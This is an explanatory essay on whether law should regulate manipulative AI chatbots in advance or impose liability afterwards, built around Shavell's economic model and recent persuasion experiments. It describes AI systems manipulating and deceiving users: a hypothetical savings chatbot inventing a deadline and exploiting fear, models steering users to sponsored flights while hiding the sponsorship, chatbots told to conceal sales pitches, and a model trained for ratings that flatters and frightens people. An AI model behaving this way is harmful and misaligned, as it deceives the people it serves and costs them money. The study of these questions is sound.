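# Regulating AI persuasion before harm or imposing liability after it

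## Persuasion, manipulation and the two times at which law can act

AI persuasion is the influence of an artificial intelligence system, usually a chatbot built on a large language model, on what a person believes or does. Much of it is useful, as when people want software to coach them through losing weight or learning a language. Some of it works by bypassing a person's judgment, and lawmakers who want to control that part can act at two times. They can impose duties on companies before anyone is harmed, as they do with new medicines, or they can let the courts make whoever caused an injury pay for it afterwards, as happens with most car crashes.

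In a hypothetical case, a 63-year-old customer tells a savings app's chatbot that she has $40,000 and will need it in two years. The company earns more when customers choose its high-risk fund, and it has instructed the chatbot to favour that fund. The chatbot replies that people her age who keep their savings in cash end up depending on their children. It also tells her, falsely, that the fund closes to new money tonight. She moves all her money into the fund, which loses a third of its value within a year. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) staged a harmless version of this conversation in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They told participants that they were trying out an AI investment platform, then had Google's Gemini 3 Pro argue for putting an imaginary $1,000 into either a stable fund or a risky one.

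A court can act after the customer has lost her money. It can order the company to compensate her if she realizes that the chatbot steered her, decides that about $13,000 is worth a lawsuit, and proves that she would otherwise have left her savings alone. The company must also still be able to pay.

Before release, a regulator could have made the company test the chatbot on a few hundred invented customers and compare the advice with what each could afford to lose. *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of investment advice from language models, found the kind of flaw that such a test would catch. The models set portfolios mainly by the risk a client claimed to tolerate, and largely ignored the client's resources, time horizon and need for ready cash. A tester can find that flaw before any saver loses money, but the test cannot show whether this particular customer would have followed the advice.

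The nearest real precedent is Charles Schwab's robo-adviser, software that allocates clients' money automatically, though not a chatbot. It kept part of each portfolio in cash. Holding cash is the opposite of pushing people into risk, but the conflict of interest was much the same. According to *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), a press release from the SEC, the US securities regulator, Schwab's own analyses showed that the allocation would be less profitable for clients under most market conditions. Schwab lent the cash out through an affiliated bank and made almost $46 million on the difference in interest, Financial Advisor reported. The misleading statements ran from 2015 to 2018. Schwab agreed to pay $187 million in June 2022, without admitting or denying the charges, according to Insurance Journal's *Charles Schwab Subsidiaries to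 Pay $187 Million to Settle SEC Charges* (2022). Clients had also sued over missed gains that they put at up to $500 million, but a judge dismissed that suit the week before the settlement, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine*. So clients got their money because a regulator enforced disclosure duties that had bound Schwab all along, but only years after the misleading statements began.

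### What counts as manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, including honest argument. A chatbot uses rational persuasion when it tells a customer the fees and past returns of two funds and recommends one on that basis. The customer can check its reasons and reject them.

Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. The remark about leaning on her children is manipulative even if she does dread becoming a burden, because the chatbot uses that dread to distract her from the question of when she needs the money. Deception is manipulation in which the manipulator deliberately causes a false belief, as with the invented deadline.

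Coercion and nudging are two related kinds of influence. Coercion forcibly narrows a person's options, as when the app freezes the customer's account until she agrees to invest. She would know this was happening. Nudging changes how a choice is presented, for instance by ticking the box for the risky fund in advance. People have long disagreed about whether nudges manipulate. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that some do, depending on whether the nudge is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or corrects one. By this test, a nutrition label isn't manipulative, but a pre-ticked box that relies on customers' inertia to sell them a risky fund probably is.

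These definitions are simpler than the philosophical accounts behind them. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Robert Noggle, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) sorts most accounts into three families, each of which has trouble with ordinary cases. The first holds that manipulation bypasses reason. Read strictly, this covers little beyond subliminal advertising, but if it includes any non-rational influence, then dressing up for a job interview counts as manipulation. The second treats manipulation as trickery, which fits Iago's treatment of Othello but leaves out nagging and peer pressure. The third treats it as pressure that falls short of coercion, which includes nagging, but most of its proponents offer it as an account of only some manipulation.

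Susser and his co-authors are close to the trickery camp. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. One objection is that guilt trips are manipulative even though people generally notice them. They reply that an overt guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at hidden influence.

This difference matters to lawmakers because a statute that defined manipulation as hidden influence could fail to cover a chatbot that openly nags customers. Akbulut and colleagues, by contrast, count appeals to guilt and pressure to conform among their eight manipulative cues, whether or not the listener sees through them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose view Noggle reports, thinks an approximate definition is enough for law if it picks out the forms worth regulating. That seems right, but someone still has to decide which forms those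 are.

The question of intention is harder to settle by approximation. Susser and Akbulut both define manipulation as intentional, and a language model may have no intentions in the ordinary sense. Noggle gives the example of an algorithm that tries many versions of a website and keeps whichever sells most. It could end up with tactics that anyone would call manipulative if a salesman used them, though no person chose them. One could deny that this is manipulation, or drop the requirement of intent. One could also attribute the manipulation to a designer who took too little care to prevent it, which closely resembles negligence in law.

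### Harm in the method and harm in the result

If the risky fund had gone up by a third, the customer would be richer and have nothing to sue over, but the chatbot would have treated her just as badly. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong done by the manipulative attempt itself, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm is the loss or injury that follows when the person's beliefs or actions change.

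Process harm and harmful outcomes can each occur without the other. Rational persuasion involves no process harm, but it can lead to a harmful outcome. In one of El-Sayed's examples, an AI system gives someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and the person then develops an eating disorder. Manipulation always involves process harm on this view, but its results may be bad, neutral or good.

A rule aimed at outcomes misses manipulation that failed, that happened to turn out well, or whose effects nobody traced. The European Union's AI Act leans towards this approach because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, its ban on certain manipulative techniques applies only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A rule aimed at process applies as soon as a chatbot issues a false deadline, but it offers no remedy to a customer ruined by an honest and well-argued recommendation.

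Not everyone accepts that process harm is a harm of its own. Those who do usually argue that manipulation damages autonomy, the capacity to make one's own decisions, and Susser and his co-authors hold that it does so even when it leaves the person better off. Klenk and Hancock reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019) that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy needs empirical proof. Sophie Gibert, in a paper that Noggle discusses, argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. If Gibert is right, a law against manipulative methods should name the right it protects.

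There is also a practical case for regulating process that avoids the philosophy. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that people whose reasoning has been impaired are more likely to choose badly, so fewer manipulative attempts should mean fewer bad outcomes. That empirical claim isn't safe to assume, because in experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, more frequent manipulative cues did not reliably coincide with more changed minds.

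### Liability, safety regulation and triggers

Liability is a duty to pay for harm after it has occurred, and the victim usually has to sue to enforce it. It comes in several forms. Under negligence, the savings company pays if it took less care than a reasonable company would have taken and the lapse caused the loss. A court would ask what testing the company did and what complaints it ignored. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so the dispute becomes whether the chatbot caused the loss. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for injuries from defective products. The defect can lie in how a particular item was made, in the design of the whole line, or in missing warnings. If a chatbot counts as a product, pushing one fund on every customer would look like a design defect.

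Safety regulation requires precautions whether or not harm has occurred. Examples include licences, compulsory tests and disclosure rules. The economist Steven Shavell treated liability and regulation as two ways to control accident risk. His *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) sets out the considerations that favour one or the other.

Every such duty needs a trigger, the fact that brings it into force. The trigger for a damages claim is an injury. The trigger for a ban on false deadlines is the forbidden act, and the regulator need not find anyone who lost money. A trigger can also be a test result, the only one of these facts that exists before the product reaches the public. Companies have begun to write test-based triggers for themselves. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes an exploratory "Critical Capability Level" at Google DeepMind,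 meant to identify models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm.

How well a legal trigger works depends on how well people can observe it. People may not notice injuries from manipulation, and test results may mean less than they appear to.

### The model, its instructions and its user

A test before release can establish different things depending on whether it measures capability, propensity or use. Capability is what a model can do. The usual measure for persuasion is efficacy, meaning how much the model changes people's beliefs or behaviour compared with a group that never talked to it. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative techniques under given instructions. Use is what a company or customer sets the model to do.

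Two experiments from 2026 help to separate the effect of the model from the effect of its instructions, because one varied the model and the other varied the instructions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models the same job as a flight-booking assistant and the same mild suggestion to favour sponsoring airlines. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as an equivalent one. Eighteen of the models recommended it more than half the time, and rates ranged widely, from 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Since the instruction was constant, the spread reflects the models' own dispositions. Recommending an expensive flight isn't manipulation in itself. Hiding the sponsorship comes closer, and Claude 4.5 Opus had a non-disclosure rate of 98%, so a model's apparent propensity to manipulate depends a good deal on which behaviour the tester counts.

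In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had about 2,000 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a randomly selected fifth of the titles were sponsored. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people picked one, not reliably more than the 22.4% who did so with an ordinary search engine. When the researchers instructed the same models to persuade, the figure rose to 61.2%, with no significant differences among the five models. In this study, the instructions accounted for nearly all of the increase in sponsored choices. Newer models have replaced most of those in both studies, so the percentages will have dated, but the contrast between the two designs still holds.

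The manipulator may be any of several parties. Sometimes the model manipulates people without anyone asking it to. A developer that trains a chatbot to win high ratings may end up with one that flatters and frightens people because doing so raises its ratings. The developer is then the natural party to place under a duty, since it controls the training. The company that deploys the model may still be responsible for what the model tells customers. Wu and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada, which had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had made up.

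In the savings example, the deploying company is the manipulator, because it wrote the instruction to favour the risky fund. It very likely did so after the developer had finished testing, and those tests could have covered such an instruction only if somebody had thought to try it.

The manipulator may instead be a user, such as a fraudster who has a general-purpose chatbot draft messages persuading a stranger to hand over a pension. The fraudster is clearly liable, but is also the person the victim is least likely to find or collect from. A regulator learns little about this case from how often a model manipulates people unprompted, because the fraudster supplies the prompting. How well the model can manipulate and how readily it refuses matter more.

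Little would be lost by waiting for harm if victims noticed manipulation, sued over it and collected compensation. But they may not notice it. Susser and his co-authors observe that people learn of manipulation only afterwards, if they ever do, and when Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots to conceal the sales pitch, participants' accuracy at identifying the promoted books fell below 10%. When the law should act therefore depends on which features of manipulation make waiting harmful, and on whether any fact available before release predicts the danger well enough to base a legal duty on it.

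## The economic model for choosing between liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell bases the choice of when the law should act on four factors: who knows more about the danger, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, how likely the injurer is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability is often the better choice because the person creating a risk often knows more about it than a regulator does. A homeowner cutting down a tree knows much better than any official whether it might hit the neighbour's garage, so it makes sense to let the homeowner choose the precautions and pay for the damage if they fail. Officials may know more about other dangers, especially those that take epidemiology or ecology to assess. The savings company from the earlier example is more like the homeowner, because it knows which fund it told its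 chatbot to favour, what it earns on that fund, and roughly what its customers can afford to lose.

The case for regulation is stronger when firms can't pay for the harm they cause or are unlikely to be sued for it. A firm with $1 million that could cause $50 million of harm can lose only its $1 million, so liability gives it no reason to guard against the other $49 million. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. A firm will similarly discount the harm if it expects some victims never to sue. Victims may not sue because they can't trace the harm to its source, because it appears only years later, or because each of them has lost too little. A regulator can require precautions in advance, regardless of the firm's assets or whether victims would sue.

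Liability can save administrative costs because courts have work only after someone is hurt, while a regulator must also check firms that would never have hurt anyone. But lawsuits are expensive. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim.

Shavell thinks existing law broadly follows these considerations, with liability governing everyday accidents and regulation governing many hazards to health and the environment. Manipulation by chatbots shares features with both groups. The company often knows most about the risk, as with the tree, but the victim may never trace the loss to its cause, as with pollution.

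### The model

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, which came out as a journal article the next year, put three of the four considerations into equations and left administrative cost for the closing discussion. In the model, a party spends an amount x on care. For a company with a chatbot, x could include the cost of testing, and also the income it gives up by not steering customers towards its most profitable fund. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident causes harm h. Society wants to minimise the sum of spending on care and expected harm:

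x + p(x)h

The level of care that does this is x*(h), the "first-best" level. It rises with h, so more dangerous parties should take more care.

A party facing only liability minimises something else:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

In these expressions, q is the probability of suit and y is the party's assets. The term min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y, since a party can't pay more than it has. If q is 1 and y is at least h, the two expressions are the same, and a selfish party does what society wants. Otherwise the party acts as if the harm were smaller than it is.

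The regulator's problem is ignorance. It knows how harm varies across parties but not how much harm any particular party would cause, so it has to set one standard for everyone. Its best choice is

s* = x*(E(h))

where E(h) is the average harm. In other words, it asks everyone to take the care that would be right for the average party.

Shavell proves five propositions about this set-up.

Under liability alone, according to Proposition 1, parties take too little care unless they are certain to be sued for the harm they cause and have enough assets to cover it. Their care increases with the harm they could do, but only until that harm equals the value of their assets.

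Proposition 2 covers regulation alone. The single standard makes low-risk parties spend too much and lets high-risk parties spend too little.

Under Proposition 3, regulation is better than liability if the probability of a lawsuit is low enough, if the parties' assets are low enough, or if the parties are similar enough for one standard to suit them all. Otherwise, liability is better.

Proposition 4 covers using liability and regulation together. If liability is still reasonably strong, the regulator should set a standard below s*. The most dangerous parties will take more care than it requires anyway because they fear being sued, so the regulator can concentrate on the rest and stop overburdening the safest ones. If liability is too weak to push anyone past s*, the standard should generally stay at s*. If suit is certain and everyone can pay, no standard is needed.

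Under Proposition 5, liability alone is best when its incentives are complete, and using liability and regulation together is best when those incentives are somewhat diluted. When they are badly diluted, regulation alone does as well as joint use, because every party does exactly what the standard requires and ignores the threat of a lawsuit.

In this model, then, two safeguards are not always better than one. The model also covers only deterrence, so a finding that liability "adds nothing" means that it prevents no further accidents, though it may still compensate some victims. Shavell argues in *Liability for Accidents* that ordinary insurance compensates people much more cheaply than lawsuits do, so the case for liability has to rest largely on its incentives. That argument fits car accidents better than AI persuasion, because few people carry insurance against being talked into a bad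 investment.

### A worked example

Shavell illustrates the model with parties who could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, every thousand-dollar amount being equally likely. Shavell's figures fit an accident probability of

p(x) = e^(−x/10)

which means that every extra $10 of care cuts the probability by about 63%. First-best care is then 10 ln(h/10). It comes to about $69 for the least dangerous party and $92 for the most dangerous. The average harm is $55,000, so the best single standard is 10 ln(5,500), or $86.12.

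Shavell tries three combinations of assets and probability of suit. The costs in this table follow from the accident function above, and each is the average per party of the cost of care plus expected harm. If every party took first-best care, the average would be $94.62.

| Assets and probability of suit | Liability alone | Regulation alone | Both together | Best standard when using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
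| $80,000 and 90% | $94.73 | $96.12 | $94.73 | $70 |
| $70,000 and 65% | $96.17 | $96.12 | $96.04 | $76 |
| $60,000 and 50% | $99.44 | $96.12 | $96.12 | $86.12 |

In the top row, liability works nearly perfectly, and the best supplementary standard is $70, which affects only the few parties that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm. In the bottom row, liability is too weak to matter, and the best policy is the $86.12 standard alone.

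Shavell reports that liability beats regulation in the middle row, but on these figures the two are effectively tied, with regulation ahead by about five cents. The joint policy does best there, as the theory predicts, but it beats regulation alone by only eight cents. In the top row it beats liability alone by about a tenth of a cent. Joint use is generally best in the model, but in this example that matters much less than not relying on liability when q is low.

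It's easy to work out what happens when q is much lower than Shavell's examples. Suppose assets are ample, so that only the probability of suit matters. A party will keep spending on care until the last dollar saves it exactly one dollar in expected damages. With this accident function, an extra dollar of care reduces expected damages by p(x)qh/10. Setting that equal to 1 gives

p(x)h = 10/q

The left-hand side is the expected harm. It equals $10 when suit is certain, whatever the size of h, and $200 when q = 0.05.

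When q drops from 1 to 0.05, a party that could cause $40,000 of harm cuts its spending on care from about $83 to $53. The chance of an accident rises from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 200. The expected harm to potential victims therefore rises by $190, while the party saves only $30.

At q = 0.05, liability alone costs an average of about $255 per party, compared with $96 for the uniform standard. Even the most dangerous party would spend only $62, less than the $69 the least dangerous party should spend. When parties have ample assets, regulation alone does better than liability alone if q is below about 0.6. Adding liability improves on an optimal standard only when q is above 0.55.

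These numbers are not estimates of the risk from AI. Nobody knows the accident function for manipulative chatbots, and the crossover at 0.6 depends on the parties' potential harms being within a factor of ten of each other. If some parties could cause a thousand times as much harm as others, a single standard would suit them much worse, and liability would remain competitive at lower values of q. The example does show how much the errors can differ in size. A crude standard costs $1.50 more per party than the optimum, while liability at q = 0.05 costs $160 more.

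### The probability of suit when the harm is manipulation

Shavell treats q as a single number. For manipulation it helps to break it into three factors. This split is an application of the model and isn't in Shavell's paper:

q = (chance that the victim notices) × (chance that a victim who notices finds suing worthwhile) × (chance that a victim who sues proves causation)

Causation belongs in the formula because a company that wins in court pays legal fees but no damages. In Shavell's illustration, a polluter pays only for the cancers it caused. Someone who can't show that the chatbot changed their decision is in the same position as a cancer patient who can't show what caused the illness.

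The factors multiply, so q can be small even when no single factor is very small. If, for illustration, a quarter of victims notice the manipulation, 40% of those sue, and half of those who sue prove their case, then q is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.05.

This makes it hard for any single reform to fix liability. If a disclosure rule made every victim notice the harm, q would rise to 0.2 and expected harm in Shavell's example would fall from $200 to $50, still five times the first-best figure. Class actions that made every noticed case worth bringing would raise q to 0.125, and a presumption of causation would raise it to 0.1. Fixing two of the three steps would raise q to at most 0.5, which is still too low for liability to add anything to a good standard. More optimistic guesses would change this conclusion. If each factor were 0.9, q would be 0.73 and liability alone would do better than the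 uniform standard.

The savings customer would have to complete all three steps. Even if she reached the last one, the company could defeat her claim by showing that many customers her age bought the same fund without talking to the chatbot.

Shavell's model takes q as fixed. This is reasonable for falling trees, since a homeowner can't do much to stop a neighbour noticing a damaged garage, but a manipulator can often keep people from noticing the manipulation, as the concealed sales pitches in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment showed. A company that fears lawsuits can therefore either manipulate less or hide the manipulation better. If hiding it is cheaper, liability may partly push companies towards the techniques that people are worst at detecting.

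The probability of suit will also vary between companies. An app that openly nags its customers is easier to catch than one that quietly misleads them. *Safety regulation vs. liability with heterogeneous probabilities of suit* extends the model to cover this variation. It finds that regulation works better than liability when the probability of suit varies enough between parties and the harm they could do doesn't vary too much, and that liability works better in the opposite case. Variation in the probability of suit makes liability less effective because the parties who are hardest to sue take the least care, even though they aren't necessarily the least dangerous.

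### Raising damages to make up for missing lawsuits

If only one victim in twenty ever collects, a court could make the company pay that victim twenty times the loss, so that the company expects to pay for all the harm it does. More generally, Shavell points out in *Liability for Accidents* that if a company causes harm h and is held liable with probability q, damages of h/q exactly offset its chance of escaping liability.

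Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, used this idea to challenge Shavell's case for combining the two instruments. Shavell's result requires courts to set damages at h even though some injurers escape suit, and Schmitz finds it unsatisfactory to base a theory on courts repeating that mistake forever. Schmitz proves that if damages rise to h/q and all injurers are equally wealthy, joint use never helps, because liability alone works better when injurers are rich enough and regulation alone works better when they are poor enough.

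But using both instruments can again be the best policy if wealth varies. Suppose that some injurers are poor enough that regulation works better for them, and others are rich enough that liability does. If the poor ones are common enough, the best policy is a standard for everyone plus liability, which affects only the rich ones' behavior. As in Shavell's model, the standard should then be lower than it would be without liability. Schmitz adds that if the regulator could set different standards for rich and poor, it would use only one instrument for each group, though a law that excused rich companies from safety rules might violate equal protection.

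This gives a more realistic reason for using liability and regulation together in AI, where a few very large companies develop models and many small ones deploy them. Raising damages also has a limit, because the company must be able to pay the multiplied award. Liability therefore gives the right incentives only for harms up to q times the company's assets. At q = 0.05, the savings customer's loss of about $13,300 would require an award of about $267,000. A large bank could pay that, but a start-up facing a dozen such awards might not be able to.

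Courts would also need to know q, which is hard to estimate because it depends on how many victims never noticed the manipulation. Bigger awards give a manipulator more reason to hide the manipulation. Multiplied damages seem best suited to cases where victims know they were manipulated but most don't sue, because the court can then at least compare the number of complaints with the number of legal claims.

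### Courts that make mistakes

In Shavell's model, courts don't make mistakes about who should pay. In practice, a company may not know what a court will later consider reasonable care, particularly with new technology. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) show in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that this uncertainty is enough to make negligence liability inefficient, even if companies can pay and victims always sue.

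When a company can't predict the standard of care that a court will apply, taking extra care reduces the number of accidents it may have to pay for and makes a court less likely to find it negligent if one happens. If the company is only slightly unsure of the standard, extra care greatly reduces its chance of being found negligent, so it takes too much care. If it is very unsure, a bit more care hardly changes that chance, and it has a fair chance of escaping liability whatever it does, so it takes too little.

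An earlier version of the paper, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), gives genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty and car accidents as an example of little uncertainty. Chatbots now involve uncertainty similar to that of genetic engineering then, because courts have had few chances to decide how much testing a careful company does before it lets a language model give financial advice.

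In this model, a minimum standard makes companies take more care, which helps if they were taking too little and makes things worse if they were already taking too much. Where it helps, the regulator should set the standard below the ideal level of care, because the remaining risk of a negligence verdict will push companies up to that level. The 1987 version suggests using regulation alone where a successful suit is impossible. Its examples include losses that affect many people but are so small that victims might not even recognise them. Some manipulation causes losses of this kind.

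The argument has two weaknesses. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the article, found a gap in the proof. The damages a company expects to pay if found negligent may differ from average damages, because courts may set a higher standard in cases where the harm was worse. They show that two mild assumptions repair the proof. Schmitz later raised a more serious objection. A regulator in this model could order the ideal level of care, so the model gives no reason to use liability. Shavell's model does give a reason, because its regulator lacks the information to do so.

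Court errors can also deter companies that do no harm. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) consider a firm deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. Some designs are safe enough without extra precautions and others are not, and a court may confuse the two after an accident. A firm with a safe design therefore risks paying damages for omitting those precautions, and it may decide not to build.

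That matters most when the plant would benefit society more than it benefits the firm, for example by reducing pollution. A regulator can help by judging the design in advance and limiting the liability of firms whose designs it judges safe. The regulator will make mistakes too, so the benefit depends on how well it tells safe designs from unsafe ones. (Whether a firm that satisfies the regulator should escape damages entirely is a separate question, and the answer depends on how valuable the activity is.)

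Schwartzstein and Shleifer worry that liability deters too much, while Shavell worries that it deters too little. Both worries can apply to persuasive AI. A company whose chatbot secretly steers people towards bad products may never be sued. A company offering honest advice about debt or diet might be sued by customers who took good advice and were unlucky, and a judge reading the transcripts might mistake frank advice for pressure. A clear rule set in advance could deter the manipulative company and reassure the honest one, as long as whoever applies it can tell them apart.

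### When only the regulator knows part of the risk

The model so far assumes that companies know more than the regulator. In an extension, Shavell lets each side know something the other doesn't. The harm is now h₁ + h₂. Each company knows its own h₁, while only the regulator knows h₂, which is the same for every company. Companies have to guess h₂, and if they guess too low, they take too little care even when they are certain to be sued.

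In Shavell's example, h₁ ranges from $0 to $90,000, while h₂ is $0, $10,000 or $20,000 with equal probability. Assets are $80,000 and the probability of suit is 90%. If regulation is used alone, the regulator's knowledge of h₂ hardly changes the best standard, which is $84.12, $86.12 or $87.80 depending on h₂. In each case, liability alone would do better.

When regulation and liability are used together, however, the best standard is $0 if h₂ is zero, $70 if it is $10,000 and $81 if it is $20,000. Liability already makes the parties act on their average guess about h₂, so the regulator is most useful when it knows that the guess is too low. The regulator should require nothing when the guess is too high.

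A pre-release test of an AI model would give a regulator this kind of knowledge only if the result met three demanding conditions. It would have to provide information about the harm people will suffer, so a count of how often a chatbot uses guilt trips wouldn't be enough unless guilt trips predict losses. It would also have to apply to many companies at once, as h₂ does, and those companies would have to be unaware of it.

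The regulator would also need a reason to regulate AI companies instead of just telling them what it knows about the risks. Shavell's reason is that some information about risk is too complex or technical to pass on easily. That is plausible for toxicology, but less so for a test report sent to a company with many machine-learning engineers.

The developer of a model is therefore a poor fit for the extension, since it usually runs the tests and sees the results before any official does. Companies that build products on someone else's model fit better. The savings company knows its customers and its own instructions, which are its h₁, but it may not know that the underlying model becomes much more coercive with people who mention being lonely. A government institute could discover this by testing the model once for hundreds of such companies. Publishing the finding would correct the companies'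 guesses but do nothing about victims who never sue. The institute could instead turn the finding into a requirement.

Tests could also help in the basic model by sorting products into groups with similar risks. The regulator could then set a different standard for each group, so fewer companies would face one that is far too strict or too lax. In Shavell's numerical example, however, perfect sorting would save at most $1.50 per party, the difference between the uniform standard and first-best care. Sorting would be worth far more if the differences in risk were larger, as they probably are between a chatbot that recommends recipes and one that recommends mortgages.

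### Objections to relying on regulators

One objection to regulating in advance is that regulators don't know enough. The legal scholar Kyle Logue argues that penalties after the fact make better use of what companies know about preventing harm, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Regulating After Harms Occur* (2017). Shavell credits liability with the same advantage, which is decisive when q is high.

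The company's superior knowledge matters much less when q is low, because a company that doesn't expect to pay has little reason to use it. In the numerical example with q = 0.05, any standard between about $57 and $254 would do better than liability alone, so a regulator aiming for $86 could require nearly three times that amount and still do better.

These sums slightly understate the harm regulation can do, because Shavell's model assumes that parties carry on with their activity however much care costs. Real companies can stop. If an excessive testing requirement led a company to withdraw a chatbot that was helping people quit smoking, these sums would leave out the loss. That is a good reason to start with a low standard, which also follows from Shavell's model when liability has some deterrent effect.

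Regulators are also slow. A rule written for this year's chatbots may be irrelevant to next year's, while a duty to pay for harm applies to any new product without amendment. But a court case starts only after the harm and can also take years. Liability can deter companies from the first day only if they believe they will eventually have to pay, so a low q is a problem here too.

Insurance could in principle provide faster supervision than either. Logue's *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation* (2016) argues that liability insurance turns liability into a form of advance regulation. An insurer that can observe a company's precautions will charge it less for taking them and can revise its terms at every renewal. But insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay. If nineteen victims in twenty never collect, the premium will reflect only the twentieth, and the insurer will have as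 little reason as the company to prevent harm to the others.

Finally, the industry may capture its regulator. Shavell acknowledges that interest groups influence the choice between the two systems, and that the theory fits actual law only approximately. A developer with ample money and most of the relevant experts is well placed to write its own rules. Courts can be influenced too. Schwartzstein and Shleifer mention earlier work suggesting that a system based purely on liability is more open to persuasion and bribery, because its larger after-the-fact penalties give defendants more to gain from a favourable decision. Multiplying damages by twenty to make up for lawsuits that are never brought would increase that gain.

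Keeping liability alongside regulation offers some protection against capture, because victims can still sue a company that has persuaded its regulator to set a weak standard. How much protection again depends on q. If victims rarely notice the harm or rarely sue, they have almost no protection when the regulator is captured.

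## Whether manipulation can be noticed after it has happened

The first factor in the probability of a lawsuit is the chance that the victim notices. For many defective products, that chance is close to one. Someone scalded when a kettle's handle snaps knows that she is hurt and what hurt her. She also knows that she would otherwise have been unharmed, because kettle handles don't normally break.

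The savings customer knows that she has lost about $13,000, but funds often lose money, and nothing about the loss suggests that the chatbot was involved. Fraud victims can more easily tell that something is wrong, because an empty account and a stranger who has stopped answering are hard to explain innocently. When a chatbot's user dies by suicide, the family may find the conversations on a phone. Manipulation that leads to a slightly worse mortgage or a changed vote leaves no such sign.

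### Why the victim may not know

Sometimes the manipulator hides the influence. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 22.3% of the people whom a chatbot had pushed towards sponsored books reported any bias when asked. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal the push, the share was 14.6%. If these figures replace the quarter assumed earlier, and the other two factors stay the same, q falls from 0.05 to about 0.045 without concealment and 0.03 with it. Neither value is an estimate for the savings app. People would presumably look harder at advice about $40,000 than at advice about a free e-book. But the researchers asked everyone directly, straight after the task, whether the system had steered them, and a savings company is unlikely to ask its customers that.

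Influence can also go unnoticed because the person being influenced helps to write the message. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty, some with an autocomplete tool that offered slanted suggestions. The attitudes of those who used the tool moved towards its position, and most of them didn't realise it. A similar earlier experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), found that more than half of the participants whose view the model opposed still called its suggestions balanced and reasonable. One explanation, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, is that users write the biased view themselves, and people often come to agree with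 what they have written.

When persuaded people look for the cause of their new belief, they usually find reasons. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of chatbots that argue people out of conspiracy theories, 584 participants whose belief had weakened explained what had persuaded them. They overwhelmingly credited the chatbot's facts, evidence and logic. They may well have been right, but people misled by false facts would probably give the same answer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up".

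Nobody can observe what the savings customer would have believed without the chatbot, and her memory of what she believed before is a poor substitute. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018), people read a text that agreed or disagreed with their beliefs and then recalled what they had believed beforehand. Their recollections leaned towards their current beliefs. A year later, the customer might sincerely remember having been keen on the fund all along. People also misremember whether a chatbot was labelled as AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 29.5% of the participants who had seen no such label reported having seen one.

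Warnings might help people notice manipulation as it happens, but the evidence is mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people who had heard that a model was politically biased were less likely to call it persuasive. But in the autocomplete experiments, warnings before or after writing made no difference. In the e-book experiment, the share of people choosing sponsored books was only about six percentage points lower with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, a difference that could have been due to chance.

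Even full disclosure afterwards may change few minds. Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their book for a dollar, then told them which books the chatbot had promoted and let them choose again. Among participants the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, and most of those who had kept theirs still did. They may have found a book they liked, in which case they lost little, or the preference the chatbot had given them may have come to feel like their own. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and the participants may not have been able to tell either.

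### What the persuasion experiments measured

A randomised experiment provides the missing comparison by exposing some people to a chatbot and not others. Akbulut and colleagues set out to elicit manipulation, but most such experiments test persuasion in general, so a large effect isn't in itself evidence of harm.

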